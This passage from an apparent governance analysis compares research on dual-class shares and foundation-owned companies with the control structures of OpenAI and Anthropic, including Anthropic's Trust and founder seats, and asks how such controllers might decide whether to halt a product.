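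Only companies with founders under 49 in top positions had the early advantage. The later discount appeared mainly at companies where insiders had sold stock but kept their votes, which widened the gap between their control and their financial stake. *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* describes a longer study by Kim and Michaely, which covered 920 companies from 1971 to 2015 and found much the same pattern. Young companies with unequal votes traded about 9% above their peers. As they matured, their profit margins, productivity and innovation weakened relative to their peers. Mature companies' shares rose 4.4% on the news that they were moving to equal votes, while young companies' shares did not gain.

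None of these studies can show that the voting structure caused the change, because founders choose when to adopt it and when to end it. Companies that investors are very eager to own at listing, for example, can demand both a high price and unequal votes. Belgium came closer to an experiment in 1934, when its parliament abolished unequal votes for all companies. On the news, shares rose in companies that had adopted the structure later and fell slightly in those that had used it from the start.

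There is also less evidence that founders cling to office than critics might expect. A study by Aran, Broughman and Pollman, which *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* also covers, matched 79 companies with unequal votes to similar companies with one share class. Boards replaced chief executives at almost the same rate in both groups, about 7% to 8% a year. Chief executives at the companies with unequal votes stayed longer, a median of 5.6 years against 4.4, because buyers acquired half as many of those companies. A typical board in that sample could still dismiss its chief executive, but the founders' three seats at Anthropic make that harder.

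### Companies that foundations own

Denmark has the longest record of foundations owning large businesses, including Novo Nordisk, the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping company Maersk. The economist Steen Thomsen and colleagues have found that these businesses change managers less often, borrow less and survive longer than other companies. They are about as profitable as companies with ordinary investors. Founders tend to leave healthy companies to foundations, which may explain part of the result.

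Thomsen and the legal scholar Henry Hansmann also asked which foundations make good owners. They studied 113 foundation-owned Danish companies between 2003 and 2008 and scored each on "managerial distance", meaning how clearly the structure separates the foundation's board from the people running the business. Companies with greater distance tended to perform better financially. They argue that board members who stand apart from the company have to judge it as an owner would.

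OpenAI would score badly on this measure, while Anthropic would score well because no trustee sits on its board. The study measured profits, so it cannot show that distance also makes a foundation better at protecting safety. The reasoning still seems to apply to safety, because a director who has just approved a product launch is badly placed to judge, in another role, whether it was a mistake.

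### The case against permanent control

Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017), in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, made the best-known argument for time limits on dual-class stock. They argued that even a founder whose skill has faded has little reason to step aside. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, its founder owns 10%, and control is worth $2 billion to the founder in status and side benefits. If equal voting rights would raise the company's value by $15 billion, the founder would gain $1.5 billion but lose the $2 billion value of control. The founder would therefore keep control, and the other shareholders would miss out on $13.5 billion. The less stock the founder owns, the weaker the incentive to give up control. Bebchuk and Kastiel proposed that dual-class structures expire after perhaps ten or fifteen years unless shareholders with no tie to the controller vote to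 extend them.

The best reply accepts that control can outlast its usefulness but disputes that a fixed date can identify when. Investors worry about a founder who has sold most of the stock or handed the votes to someone else. A rule can refer to those events directly, whereas a fixed date will come too early at some companies and too late at others. R Street Institute's *Time-Based Sunsets and the Problem of Early Unifications of Dual-Class-Share Structures* (2019) attacked the Council of Institutional Investors' seven-year limit, calling a compulsory one "extremely unwise". Cremers and colleagues' figures weaken that reply, since the discount they found starts in about the seventh year. But it is an average across hundreds of companies, and many founders will have been worth keeping in control for longer.

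Anthropic's founder share has an event rule, but the rule depends on how many founders remain, not on how much stock they own. As the founders carry out their pledge to give away most of their equity, they will move towards the position Bebchuk and Kastiel warn about, in which controllers own little of the company, and the terms of the share do not adjust for this.

The argument for a time limit is weaker in the case of the Trust. If its designers are right that the Trust will be needed more as AI becomes more powerful, a time limit would remove the trustees when they were needed most.

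### What carries over

Most of the controllers in these cases own a large part of the company they control.

| Company and controller | Stake in the company | Power over the board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novo Nordisk, foundation | More than 25% | More than 70% of the votes |
| Hershey, school trust (2008) | About 30% | More than 75% of the votes |
| Meta, Mark Zuckerberg | About 13% | About 61% of the votes |
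| New York Times, family trust | A few per cent | Elects about 70% of directors |
| OpenAI, Foundation | About 22%, by outside estimate | Appoints all nine directors |
| Anthropic, founders | About 9% together | Choose three of seven directors |
| Anthropic, the Trust | None | Elects four of seven directors |

*The Governance of Dual Class Firms* reviews a study of US companies from 1995 to 2002, which found that companies were worth more when insiders had a larger claim on the profits. This result held under every method the researchers tried. Anthropic's Trust does badly by that standard, and investors have reason to worry about it.

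These precedents are a fairly good guide to how formal control would work at OpenAI and Anthropic. Outside investors have rarely broken a legally sound control structure, and a controller with clear authority over the board can act within weeks.

The precedents are a much poorer guide to how OpenAI's Foundation or Anthropic's Trust would use its power over AI, because none of these controlling owners has had to consider whether its company should stop selling its product. Novo Nordisk's foundation gives away money that comes from selling drugs, Hershey's trust depends on chocolate sales, and the New York Times carries out its mission by publishing the newspaper it sells.

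The closest example comes from CVS, a pharmacy chain with no controlling foundation, trust or founder. It stopped selling cigarettes in 2014 because it thought they had no place in a health business, and gave up about $2 billion in annual sales, less than 2% of its revenue. Anthropic's trustees could face a decision about a model that was expected to bring in most of the next year's revenue.
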